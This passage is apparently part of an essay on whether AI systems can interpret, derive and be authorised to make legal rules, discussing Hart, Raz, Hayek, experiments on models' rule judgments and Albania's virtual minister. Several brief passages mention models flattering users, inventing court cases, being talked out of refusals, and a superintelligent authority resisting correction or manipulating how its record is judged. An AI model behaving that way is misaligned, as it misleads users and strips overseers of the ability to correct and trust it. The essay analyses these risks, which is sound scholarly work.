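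Step 1 may also rest on a misreading of Wittgenstein. *The Paradox in PU § 201*, an essay on the passage about rules and courses of action, argues that he is attacking the idea that an act of interpretation must come between an expression and its use. A driver who brakes at a red light has not chosen among several interpretations of the light. If following a rule is fundamentally a trained ability that shows in what people do, the regress never starts, and the question becomes what kinds of things can acquire that ability.

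Badea and Artus are right that bad interpretations become more dangerous as a machine gains more power to act. A perverse reading of a rule can do less harm in a system that advises a doctor on reasonable alternatives than in one that releases the doses itself.

### A shared world

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt does think that machines lack something which following a legal norm requires. Hildebrandt (2021), in *The Nature of Rules Inferred by Way of ALI* (artificial legal intelligence), compares legal norms with the rules that a system infers from legal data. Her argument, in steps, is roughly this:

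1. People apply legal norms against a background of tacit knowledge, which they gain by living in a shared world. Wittgenstein's term for such a way of living is a "form of life".
2. A computing system does not live in that world and has only the data that people's activities leave behind.
3. From those data it can infer patterns in past decisions, but nobody can train it on future data.
4. Applying a norm to a new case takes the background as well as the pattern.
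5. Therefore the rules it infers differ in kind from legal norms, even if it simulates human judgments well.

Slides from COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, make the second step more specific. A collection of legal texts leaves out the real-life experience that shaped them and how the norms developed in practice.

Suppose that in its first 200 decisions the regulator nearly always treated a distant hospital as a reasonable alternative, because its officials lived in the capital and saw a four-hour journey as a minor burden. A system that predicts decisions will reproduce this habit. A judge can call the habit a mistake, because a norm is a standard for criticising decisions, including all 200 of these. Hildebrandt is therefore right that a pattern in decisions is not a norm. This is Kripke's distinction between what the woman will answer and what she ought to answer.

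Her conclusion about machines depends on the stronger claim that a machine can have nothing except the pattern. A language model is also trained on complaints from rural patients, appeal judgments and books on medical ethics, which it could use to criticise the 200 decisions. Judges cannot learn from future data either. Hildebrandt answers that language allows people to imagine the future, while a system can only predict it, but experiments could test whether a model copes with cases that nobody foresaw.

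She is more persuasive about what happens when people prepare a norm for a machine. She holds that legal judgment "is not computable", yet people can make it computable in different ways. She means that somebody has to choose measurable stand-ins before a program can calculate anything, which is not Turing's sense of the word. A software team might turn "no reasonable alternative" into "no other licensed treatment within 100 kilometres". The program then gives exact answers, but the third patient's religion no longer counts. The team has changed the rule, and the people bound by it may never learn that the team could have chosen differently.

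*Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* reports Hildebrandt's related worry that words such as "reasonableness" keep law open to dispute, whereas code merges enactment, interpretation and application into a single step. This objection is stronger against conventional software than against language models, which can work with the words themselves instead of a coded substitute. It still has some force against models because their developers chose which answers to reward.

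### Norms as prices

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, looks for the limit in how developers train these systems:

1. A system responds to norms only if it treats some boundaries as beyond any trade-off and can halt when something threatens one. The halt must come from a mechanism outside the system's own calculations.
2. Training on human feedback compresses accuracy, safety, politeness and everything else into one score, and the resulting system does nothing but maximise.
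3. With a single score, a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs any boundary.
4. For a maximiser, a refusal is one more output with a score, so it never really halts.
5. Therefore no such system can respond to norms, however capable it becomes.

In Sarma's illustration, a system gives up accuracy worth 100 points for user satisfaction worth 101. Evidence of this includes models agreeing with users' false statements and inventing court cases when they should admit that they have none. A model at the clinic might likewise find that a desperate applicant has "no reasonable alternative" because its human raters preferred kind answers.

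The second premise rests on a confusion between how a system came about and how it runs. Training uses a score to adjust the model. The finished model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and picks from them, without using that score or searching for the answer that would earn the most. Sarma accepts a similar distinction for people: evolution selected brains for reproductive success, but people act on the mechanisms it left them and do not calculate fitness at every step. Training also leaves mechanisms behind, so the same defence should apply to a language model.

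A single score can also include a rule that no benefit outweighs. For example, a decision could earn 1,000 points if it keeps the medicine from patients with damaged livers, and between 0 and 999 points for all its other merits. The worst safe decision would then score higher than the best unsafe one. Sarma would call this a heavily weighted preference rather than a true boundary, but both would always produce the same decisions. Actual training does not produce such clean priorities, and users do talk models out of their refusals. Sarma's warning is sound on this point, but it describes a practical limit.

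The first premise also fits the exception poorly. To decide whether a four-hour journey is reasonable, an official has to weigh the journey against the benefit. Someone who refused to trade anything off could not apply the word "reasonable". The ban on treating patients with damaged livers is different, and the regulator could enforce it with a separate check that blocks the dose. Sarma objects that such a check is external management of an instrument and that the system still does not govern itself, but the check protects the patient's liver equally well whether or not the system governs itself. Sarma also holds that no outside observation can establish that the halting mechanism is present, even in a human, so a regulator could not use the mechanism to choose between a doctor and a model.

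### Tests on unseen cases

If agreement in practice is what counts, researchers need cases that a model cannot have memorised. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, wrote some. They took four rules from an earlier experiment with human participants, one of them Hart's ban on vehicles in the park, and composed new stories to match the published ones. In each set of stories, a rule's words and its purpose sometimes point in different directions. For a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions, the new cases were these:

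| Case | Breaks the words | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vicky brings her noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| Louis brings a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Paula brings a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Josh brings a friend to lunch | No | No |

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) rated how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule. The researchers ran each model 240 times and finished in January 2025. None of the models had training data from after May 2024, so their training data did not include the new stories. The rule's wording and purpose both influenced the ratings of people and of every model, for both new and old stories.

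Nunes and his co-authors had predicted that the two sets of stories would have the same effect, but people gave the rule's words slightly less weight in the new set, where the estimated effect fell from 3.08 to 2.78. All four models shifted in the same direction. They could not have copied this shift from published results, because none had been published.

A second experiment used four newer and cheaper models, varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. The models' average ratings still correlated with people's (median about 0.91, minimum 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Half of the 32 kinds of case were easy because the rule's words and purpose agreed, and including them raised the correlations. But purpose had its own effect on the models' ratings under every instruction and on both scales, so the models were not just matching words.

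People who must answer within four seconds tend to judge by a rule's purpose, while those who must wait fifteen seconds tend to judge by its words. Telling a model about a time limit doesn't change how much time it has, so a competent model should ignore the instruction. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did, but two of the newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the human pattern, possibly because they had learned it from published work. This effect was much less robust than the effects of words and purpose, and changing the instructions often removed it. A further experiment tested models available by July 2026 and found that extra reasoning made little difference for most of them.

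These were short stories about everyday rules, and the human participants were not judges. Legal disputes are harder for the models. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes work with a law professor on the ordinary meaning of legal terms. The leading models' answers correlated somewhat with human judgments and were less sensitive to the wording of the question than those of smaller models. But the leading models still sometimes gave an implausible answer when the researchers asked for a plain yes or no.

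The regulator could run its own version by writing fifty invented applications in which the words "no reasonable alternative" and the purpose of the exception support different decisions, having doctors and patients decide them, and comparing their decisions with the model's. Close agreement would show that the model extends the rule as these people do, but not that they are right. If they were as indifferent to long journeys as the officials, the model would get full marks for decisions that reflected the same indifference.

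### How much of the limit belongs to machines

The regress of interpretations and the penumbra are features of rules themselves, so no drafter, human or machine, could word the exception to decide every application in advance. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the hope of specifying in words everything that should be done "the dead dream of legal formalism". But a drafter can supply examples. The paper suggests that AI write candidate rules together with cases that illustrate them, and that people then respond to both.

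Software can also check part of the work of applying an open-textured phrase. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that it could verify whether an argument addresses every required factor, in the right order and with valid steps. For the exception, it could confirm that a decision covered side effects, travel and conscience. It could not confirm that the decision gave each the right weight, and neither could a human supervisor without making the same judgement again.

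Current models did differ from people in one way in the experiments. Their ratings of the same case varied less. On the seven-point scale, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) averaged 1.16 for people, against 0.57 to 0.70 for the four models in the first experiment, even though Nunes and colleagues had tuned each model's randomness to bring its spread as close to the human one as they could. The gap was statistically clear for two of the models. Less spread is desirable in an easy case, but in the penumbra disagreement is part of the evidence about what a phrase means.

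US judges have already consulted chatbots about contested words; Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a single confident answer hides the competing readings at issue in the lawsuit and presents a value choice as a fact about language. Fifty doctors in fifty clinics would probably disagree about the patient whose religion forbids blood products, and their disagreement could show the regulator that the exception needed work. If the clinics all used one model, they would mostly get the same answer, and the regulator might never notice that there was anything to decide.

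## What makes a text a binding rule

A town council passes an ordinance banning lorries from the market square before seven in the morning, and a language model with no connection to the council prints the same text, word for word. A driver who unloads his lorry in the square at six owes a fine for breaking the council's ordinance, but nobody could fine him for breaking the model's printout. This would be true even if the model understood every word and could judge better than any court whether a doubtful vehicle counts as a lorry.

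### How a text gets its status

Searle's formula, that X counts as Y in context C, explains part of the difference. A high wall keeps strangers out because of how it is built. Suppose it crumbles to a line of stones that the villagers and their neighbours still treat as the boundary. The stones now do the wall's job only because people accept that they mark a border. Searle calls this a status function. Marriages and ordinances have status functions too. In the lorry case, X is the text that a majority voted for at a proper meeting, Y is an ordinance, and C is the legal order the town belongs to.

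People accept a general procedure, and any text that goes through it becomes a binding rule, whether or not they approve of that text. Most drivers have never read the ordinance, and some of those who have will hate it. The student's printout is not binding because it never went through the procedure.

Hart's theory of law explains where the procedure gets its authority. The ordinance is valid because a statute lets councils regulate traffic, and the statute is valid because parliament passed it. Parliament's acts are law under what Hart called the rule of recognition, the standard that officials use to identify the law of their system, since there is no higher statute to cite. This rule exists because judges and civil servants use it and criticise colleagues who depart from it. In Hart's view, ordinary citizens need only obey most of the law most of the time, so legal validity rests mainly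 on officials accepting that rule.

### Three claims in one argument

These ideas lead to an argument against machine lawmaking:

1. A text is a governance rule only if it binds people.
2. It binds them only if it meets criteria that people, above all officials, accept.
3. A machine can produce a text, but it cannot produce that acceptance.
4. Therefore machines cannot generate governance rules.

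The argument's premises are plausible, but they also apply to a retired judge who drafts a perfect ordinance at home. She has not made law either, yet nobody concludes that people cannot generate rules. "Generate" can mean working out what a rule should require or giving it binding force, and the argument is only about binding force.

It is also easy to hear three different claims in the conclusion:

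- A machine's output is not law until a legal order authorises it.
- No legal order could authorise a machine to make law.
- No legal order ought to do so.

The lorry example supports the claim that a machine's output needs authorisation to be binding, as any author's text does. It is irrelevant to whether a legal order could or should give a machine the power to make law.

### Whether a legal order could authorise a machine

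Rabanos and Spaić explain that legal authority always depends on a power-conferring norm, which lays down who has a power, how they may use it and what follows when they do. The form of such a norm does not limit the power to people, and some machine output already binds. Engel (2026) points out in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that traffic lights replaced policemen long ago. On some motorways, software lowers the speed limit on overhead signs when sensors detect a queue, and drivers who ignore the signs risk a fine. The limit applies to everyone on that stretch, so it is a small general rule, even though no person chose it at the time. However, people chose the formula in advance, so the software calculates a number rather than deriving a policy.

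The main argument that a machine could never have wider powers is about intention. Rabanos and Spaić find in Joseph Raz and other legal philosophers the view that an authority makes law only through an act that expresses its intention to make that law, and they hold that language models have no intentions. If both points are right, a model's output could not be law even if a statute declared it to be.

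Rabanos and Spaić reply by distinguishing three intentions a legislator may have: to make a law, to give it particular content, and to change how people behave. Someone who prompts a model for a bill can intend to make law and change behaviour without having any particular clause in mind. A city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, did this in 2023 with a 49-word prompt to ChatGPT, and the council passed the result without knowing its origin. The case shows that law does not need an author who meant its clauses, but it leaves open whether law needs some intention, because the councillors intended to adopt the text when they voted.

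Rabanos and Spaić draw on theorists who hold that a text's legal force does not depend on what its author meant. Karl Olivecrona held that once a text has gone through certain formalities and carries the label "law", people respond to the label, whatever anybody meant by the text. Francesca Poggi argues that members of a legislature share an intention to take part in a procedure and accept its result as law, but no intention about what the resulting text means. Rabanos and Spaić conclude that a text can be law without an intentional author if the community uses it as law, although a legal system may choose to require such an author.

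On this reply, people are still essential, because they have to adopt the procedure and treat its results as law. But they could do that when the procedure uses a machine. Citizens might approve a constitution under which a model sets the town's parking charges every January. This would raise some questions that don't arise with a parliament. For example, a model can give a different answer each time it runs, so the constitution would need to specify the version, the input and which run counts, which would be awkward to draft but possible.

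Some existing constitutions are an obstacle to letting machines make binding rules. In Germany, according to Engel, only officials whose appointment traces back through the government and parliament to the voters may exercise state power. Exceptions need an explicit justification, such as the superior expertise of a private body. A German ministry therefore could not simply hand its rule-making to a model, but other legal systems may have different requirements.

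### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania seemed to give a machine public office when Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, an AI system, as a "minister" who would tackle corruption (AP, 2025). Diella had begun as an assistant on the government's online services. It later addressed parliament after Rama, who had taken responsibility for it under a presidential decree, gave it the floor, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

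Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages about the virtual minister in two decrees. They argued that the president had no basis in the constitution or the law for creating a new ministerial structure. The Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, and Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the decrees stay in force.

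The Court rejected the challenge without endorsing machine ministers. It stated, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The disputed wording had a legal effect on the prime minister as an individual, but it created no new powers or structures, so the Court could not review it as a general legal act. The Court also could not examine the appointment of an office-holder, because it found that no office-holder existed.

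The full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the Court described Diella as a program that has no legal capacity, cannot act independently and therefore has no rights of its own. The rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. It is not a ministry either, since it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. Legally, it is a tool for processing data in public procurement. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions.

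Diella therefore has the title of minister but none of the powers, which is largely why the challenge failed. Rama could call a program a minister, but it has a minister's status only if it meets the legal order's own criteria. The Court did not have to decide whether Albanians could change those criteria. An ordinary statute might not be enough, because the Court derived its principle from the rule of law. But the law already gives companies and ministries, which are not living beings either, the assets and legal responsibility that Diella lacks. Handling tenders also differs from lawmaking, since a minister who did it would mostly apply rules that others had made.

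### Whether obeying a machine could be justified

If a legal order could authorise a machine, the remaining question is whether it should. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority has to be useful to the people it directs. Under its central test, the normal justification thesis, an authority has a claim on people if they are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to them by treating its directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies this theory to AI in government.

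Suppose a doctor has twelve patients who might benefit from the muscle-disease medicine. She has reasons to treat those who would gain most, to avoid damaging their livers, and to be fair to patients at other clinics. She cannot see the other clinics' lists, so without a common rule she would probably favour her own patients. A common rule helps her act on all her reasons at once. If a machine's rule did this better than her own judgement, Raz's test would favour following it, because the test does not depend on what the rule-maker is made of. The result can also vary by subject, so the machine's rules might meet the test when they cover liver monitoring but not when they cover whether a patient's religion makes an alternative unreasonable.

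Once the doctor accepts the rule, it is supposed to replace her own weighing of the reasons. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that Raz's reasoning does not support so much deference, because outcomes are likely to be better if people obey by habit but can break the habit in exceptional cases. That seems right for the medicine, where the doctor should follow the queue without reconsidering it for each patient, but stop if the next patient's liver failed yesterday.

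Raz also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, a condition Placani examines and criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If the condition stands, the machine's rule must be better than the doctors' judgement, and the doctors must be able to find out that it is, perhaps by comparing clinics that follow it with clinics that do not. With one year's supply for 2,000 patients, the results may arrive after most of the doses have gone.

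Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* rejects the normal justification thesis, both as a reason for an individual to accept an authority and as a test of a state's legitimacy. The intuition is that a neighbour who would manage your savings better than you do still has no right to manage them. The objection applies to human experts as much as to machines. But an elected council can cite the votes it won, whereas the only case for an unelected machine's authority is its competence.

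### Having a say and being able to object

Democratic objections start from that difference. Even if a machine's rules served everyone perfectly, citizens would have no share in making them. Political scientists call legitimacy from participation "input legitimacy" and legitimacy from solving problems "output legitimacy".

Engel and colleagues studied whether people value having a say for its own sake or as a way of getting the result they want. Participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations. By default, a random draw picked the recipient, but participants could pay to have a vote in the choice. The more influence a vote gave them, the more they paid for it and the better they complied with the tax. However, most believed, correctly, that other people would vote for organisations they liked themselves. Engel and colleagues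 conclude that participants wanted a say mainly as a way of getting the result they wanted. This weakens the claim that people value participation for its own sake, but the alternative to voting was a lottery, so the experiment did not test whether people would give up their vote to a machine that chose well.

Another of Engel's experiments gives voters a more practical reason to object. Four language models responded to three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. In two versions, Claude was very hesitant to intervene, while the other three models readily sacrificed the one person. A regulator that switched model suppliers might therefore change the aims behind its rules without anyone voting for the change.

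The republican tradition in political philosophy raises a further objection. For Philip Pettit, people are unfree when someone has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person is kind and never uses it. On this view, the medicine rule should be judged mainly by whether patients and courts can challenge it and enforce a change. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* recommends designing automated systems so that people can appeal against their decisions and courts can overrule them. With today's systems, this is a matter of institutional design, but it becomes harder if the machine is far more capable than anyone who might overrule it.

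### Rost's six conditions

Rost (2026) examines that extreme case in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost assembles six conditions that any governing institution should meet, tests each one on an existing institution, and then applies them to an imagined superintelligent authority, a system much more capable than any human institution across most areas of government. The system is cautiously designed, with a limited mandate that needs regular renewal. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and it at least tries to do its job.

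| Condition | Existing example | Problem with a superintelligent authority | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS scores in criminal sentencing | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot assess its explanations | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) | Roman dictators | It could resist the limits it is meant to accept | Technical progress |
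| Non-domination | European Commission | Citizens cannot effectively contest its decisions | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity (deciding at the lowest effective level) | National parliaments' objections to EU bills | Its mandate keeps growing | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost calls four of the failures structural, meaning that they would arise in any version of the arrangement. These are the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. The system's mandate could grow through democratic steps, as a legislature might see it handle one problem well and give it another, until little remains for anyone else to decide.

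People could lose all the safeguards on a superintelligent authority together, because understanding its reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions all depend on their ability to evaluate what it does. With a central bank, one weak safeguard does not disable the others, since legislators can still question and replace its governors even if it explains itself badly. Raz's test also becomes less reliable under a superintelligent authority, because a system that predicts people well enough could shape the measures by which they judge its record.

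Rost considers failing any one of the six conditions enough to reject a proposal, but concedes that existing institutions do not satisfy all six perfectly. That standard might also rule out the European Commission, so the verdict is more informative as a comparison than as a pass or fail.

The legitimacy result also depends on the disputable assumption that citizens must be able to follow the reasoning that produced a rule. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that no human mind could follow, and expects the second kind from a superintelligence. But citizens need to assess the rule and the case for it, and they can often do that without knowing how it was found. A system might search through millions of eligibility rules in ways nobody understands and return one page containing a rule and reasons that a patients' group can dispute line by line.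 Citizens could not assess the rule this way if the case for it rested on predictions that only the system could check.

### Recognition by the governed

Rost and Raz ask whether a machine's authority would be justified, while Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks whether the people living under it would believe it was justified. Legitimacy in this sense is recognition by the governed. Abiri separates it from alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely, so even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. Abiri's evidence is social media, which gave far more people a chance to speak and organise but left many asking why a few companies should set the rules.

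This kind of recognition differs from Hart's. Officials can accept an ordinance as valid even when the public sees it as an imposition, and the public can respect rules that no court would enforce.

Abiri proposes three principles for regulators. Integration means making the rules for AI in bodies that a community already treats as authoritative. Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms that people there know and trust. Contestation means letting people appeal to an impartial reviewer who can change the outcome. For the medicine, the regulator might debate the model's draft at its usual public hearings, send each rejected patient a short letter of reasons, and let an independent panel reverse decisions. Abiri doubts that companies can get the same result by copying legal forms. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what users may post, may improve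 how the company uses its power, but it cannot justify the company having that power.

Abiri's approach predicts resistance better than it identifies good government, since people have recognised some terrible rulers as rightful. It also doesn't permanently rule out machines as rule-makers. A public that had lived for decades under good machine-made rules, and had often seen its objections succeed, might come to recognise their source as rightful.

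### Content and status

If the student sends the printout to the council and the council adopts it, the text becomes law without a word changing. No increase in the model's capability could have made it law, so by that measure this is a limit in principle, even though the council can remove it with a vote. The need for recognition restricts who can make a rule binding, but it doesn't restrict who can work out what the rule should require.

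Status affects content in one way, through interpretation. Judges who are unsure what a provision means often look for what its makers intended. If the regulator's board had debated "no reasonable alternative" and mentioned religious objections, a court could use the minutes to decide the case of the patient who refuses blood products. If the board had approved a model's wording without discussion, the court would have less evidence of intent and might interpret the same text as a different rule.

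Whether a rule is good also depends partly on whether people will accept it. A lottery for the medicine might be the fairest scheme in theory and still fail because doctors refuse to run it. Whoever derives the rule has to anticipate that refusal, which requires knowledge from inside the clinics.

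## The knowledge and feedback that institutions supply

Suppose parliament passes a statute authorizing a machine to write the medicine rule. The machine's text would bind every clinic, but the machine would still have to work out what the rule should require. Human regulators get a lot of help with this. Clinics report what happens on the wards, patients argue at hearings, doctors' reactions to each rule become visible a year later, and courts deal with cases that nobody foresaw. Without this help, a machine with full legal authority might still derive bad rules.

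### What the clinics know

A nurse at a rural clinic knows that the bus from the valley stops running when the river floods, and that one of her patients always says he feels fine. Neither fact is in the trial report, but both affect whether a monthly liver test will work.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) based his case against central economic planning on knowledge of this kind. He wrote that the problem would be "purely one of logic" if one mind had all the relevant information, but that people each hold incomplete and often contradictory pieces of it. Statistics lose much of the detail because compilers have to group things that differ in place or quality. A report that 40 patients missed their liver test doesn't distinguish the man cut off by the flood from the man who forgot. Markets get round this through prices. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and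 users economise without needing to know about the mine. The regulator has no price to guide it because nobody sells places in the queue.

Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully state it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of a cyclist who can keep his balance but cannot tell anyone how. The nurse may likewise notice that a patient is getting weaker without being able to list the signs. Together, these points make an argument:

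1. A good rule has to fit local circumstances.
2. Knowledge of those circumstances is scattered among many people, who cannot put all of it into words or figures.
3. A central rule-maker has only what people can send it.
4. Therefore a central rule-maker lacks some of the knowledge that a good rule requires.

Nothing in the argument is specific to machines. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses it against human legislators who want to regulate AI.

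Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think that AI is making premise 2 less true. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, who might run the cafes in a chain. While a manager's knowledge of her neighbourhood cannot leave her head, the chain does better if she owns her cafe, because she then has more reason to learn what her customers like. Once AI turns that knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the gains from coordinating the cafes may outweigh this advantage. For N similar cafes, of which headquarters can keep track of K, central ownership is sure to be better if

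λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of her uncoordinated return that she could earn without headquarters. With 40 cafes and α = 0.2, λ has to exceed about 4.8 if headquarters can keep track of only ten cafes, but only about 1.2 if it can keep track of all 40.

The formula compares ways of owning a firm, and it assumes that AI can capture what the manager knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support that assumption with examples such as Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. But in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to their chapter, Goldfarb points out that headquarters have tacit knowledge too. AI could give a single restaurant the forecasting skills of a large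 chain. Similarly, it could give a rural clinic the regulator's expertise and reduce the need for detailed national rules.

On the other side, Zou (2025) argues in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that data are not the same as knowledge, and that much economic knowledge arises only when people act. The AI company Thinking Machines also agrees with Hayek, stating that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting (quoted in DBx, 2026).

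Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes the most detailed case about tacit knowledge. In its example, a bank manager senses that something is wrong from a borrower's posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last time. Polanyi thought that no theoretical training could replace a driver's skill. The essay concedes that cars now drive themselves, so a machine can acquire at least some skills that nobody can put into words. It also argues that somebody must decide what to record about the meeting, and that any system trained on the recording inherits that person's judgement about what matters. This is true, but the bank manager also learned from other people what to look for.

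A language model could interview every nurse and patient, ask follow-up questions and keep the full answers, so it would not have to group cases as a statistician does. That would solve much of the problem of scattered knowledge, but a clinic that wants more doses would still have a reason to exaggerate. Some institutions remove the reason to lie. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of auctions, in which a central auctioneer collects valuations that only the bidders know. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. The regulator could not auction the medicine without favouring the rich, so it would need other checks, such as inspections.

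Interviews also cannot collect what nobody knows yet. If a clinic tries evening appointments and finds that far fewer patients miss their tests, the trial has produced new knowledge. Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as concerned with the creation of information as much as with its use. A machine can order the trial, but like any human regulator it has to wait for the result. The need to wait is a limit in principle, while scattered and tacit knowledge pose mostly practical problems.

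Hayek's remedy makes the problem smaller for rules than for economic plans. He thought a planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", and a rule can do that too. For example, it could let the treating doctor postpone a liver test by up to two weeks. To write that clause, a machine needs the information that buses sometimes fail, but not which ones do.

### Preferences that form during discussion

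Suppose the regulator polls 200 patients one morning, and 120 want early-stage patients to go first. At a hearing that afternoon, a late-stage patient says she could accept waiting if the regulator reserved a fifth of the doses for late-stage patients. By evening, most of those present favour the reserve, which was not an option in the poll. Even a perfect record of everyone's opinions that morning would have omitted the preference that mattered, because people formed it only after she spoke.

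The Cosmos Institute essay draws a commercial parallel with the Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, yet people wanted the Walkman once it existed. A single product is weak evidence, and the surveys may have asked the wrong questions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues more generally that when a group judges some actions right and others wrong, a person's preferences among those actions depend partly on how they expect the group to respond. If so, a patient who hears what others consider fair may change what she wants, and asking her alone at home would not reveal the later preference.

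A machine might try to predict the hearing instead. If the outcome depends on who speaks first, an accurate forecast would list several outcomes, and choosing one would be a decision the patients had not made. If every version of the hearing would end the same way, the forecast could supply the content of the rule, although patients might still object to being left out. The limit is therefore one of principle, and it applies to anyone who wants to gather complete preferences before the hearing, including a minister who drafts the rule in advance. A machine could still hold the hearing and draft the rule afterwards.

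### How people respond to the rule

In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people formed their behaviour under the old one. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the related observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control.

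Both apply if the medicine rule defines "early-stage" as a score of at least 60 on a mobility test. In past records, 2,000 patients scored 60 or more, and the medicine would give them an average of three more years of healthy life each. Another 1,000 scored between 55 and 59 and would gain one year each. The regulator has 2,000 doses, so it expects the rule to produce 2,000 × 3 = 6,000 more years of healthy life.

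The test involves some judgement, and once a dose depends on the score, doctors add five points for half of the 1,000 patients just below the line. Now 2,500 patients qualify for 2,000 doses. If a lottery decides among them, about 1,600 doses go to patients whose true score is 60 or more and 400 go to the others. The total gain is 1,600 × 3 + 400 × 1 = 5,200 years. The forecast was 800 years too high although every past record was accurate, which is Lucas's point. The score also means less than it did, as Goodhart's law predicts, because a recorded 60 or more used to indicate an average gain of three years and now indicates 2.6.

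If every doctor added exactly five points, the regulator could raise the cut-off to 65 and select the original 2,000 patients again. If only half did, the new cut-off would exclude honest doctors' patients whose true scores are 60 to 64. The best cut-off depends on how many doctors will inflate scores, and the regulator cannot learn this from the old records because doctors had no reason to inflate scores then.

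A real allocation rule had large effects of this kind. In October 2018 the US organ transplant network changed its priorities for donor hearts. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* explains that patients on certain temporary devices, including balloon pumps that support the heart from inside the aorta, moved up the list. Stable patients with longer-term implanted pumps moved down. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* reports that the use of balloon pumps to support patients until a transplant then rose by more than 300 per cent. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* looked at three less common groups of heart patients. Most joined the list in the fourth tier of urgency but tended to be in the second by the time of their transplant, apparently because doctors had given them balloon pumps.

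Gaming may not explain all of this. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found a similar shift in the kinds of patients and devices, but suggests that the new rule may have directed hearts to sicker patients, as intended, and that better technology may have kept more of them eligible. Still, a machine trained only on records from before 2018 would probably have underestimated the demand for balloon pumps, whatever the doctors' motives.

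A regulator could first test rules in simulation, as researchers have done with tax schedules on simulated taxpayers. A simulation in which half of the doctors add five points could find the best cut-off for that case, but it could not discover that real doctors behave this way. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap. Its simulated central planner is given a noisy signal of true demand and a correction from local information, so the experiment does not test how a planner would discover that information. A pilot in a few clinics would give the regulator some evidence about real doctors. This limit is practical, and Lucas originally raised it against human economists.

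A machine might also write a better rule by leaving out something it can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result in economics about jobs with several tasks, only some of which can be measured. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and less of everything else, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, if the regulator paid clinics for every patient treated within a month, they might rush the liver checks. The regulator could do better by paying nothing extra for speed, even though speed is easy to measure.

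### Who fills the gaps

A clinic's fridge breaks down one evening, and three doses will be useless by morning. The rule is that patients get doses in queue order, but the next three live four hours away. The nurse gives the doses to patients further down the queue who are already on the ward. She expects her colleagues to approve, and a court to agree if anyone complains.

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts are nearly always incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons from economics and law. People can't foresee every situation, writing down all the terms costs too much, and a court may be unable to check some of the facts. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because a court will know more when the problem arises. All of these reasons apply to the medicine rule.

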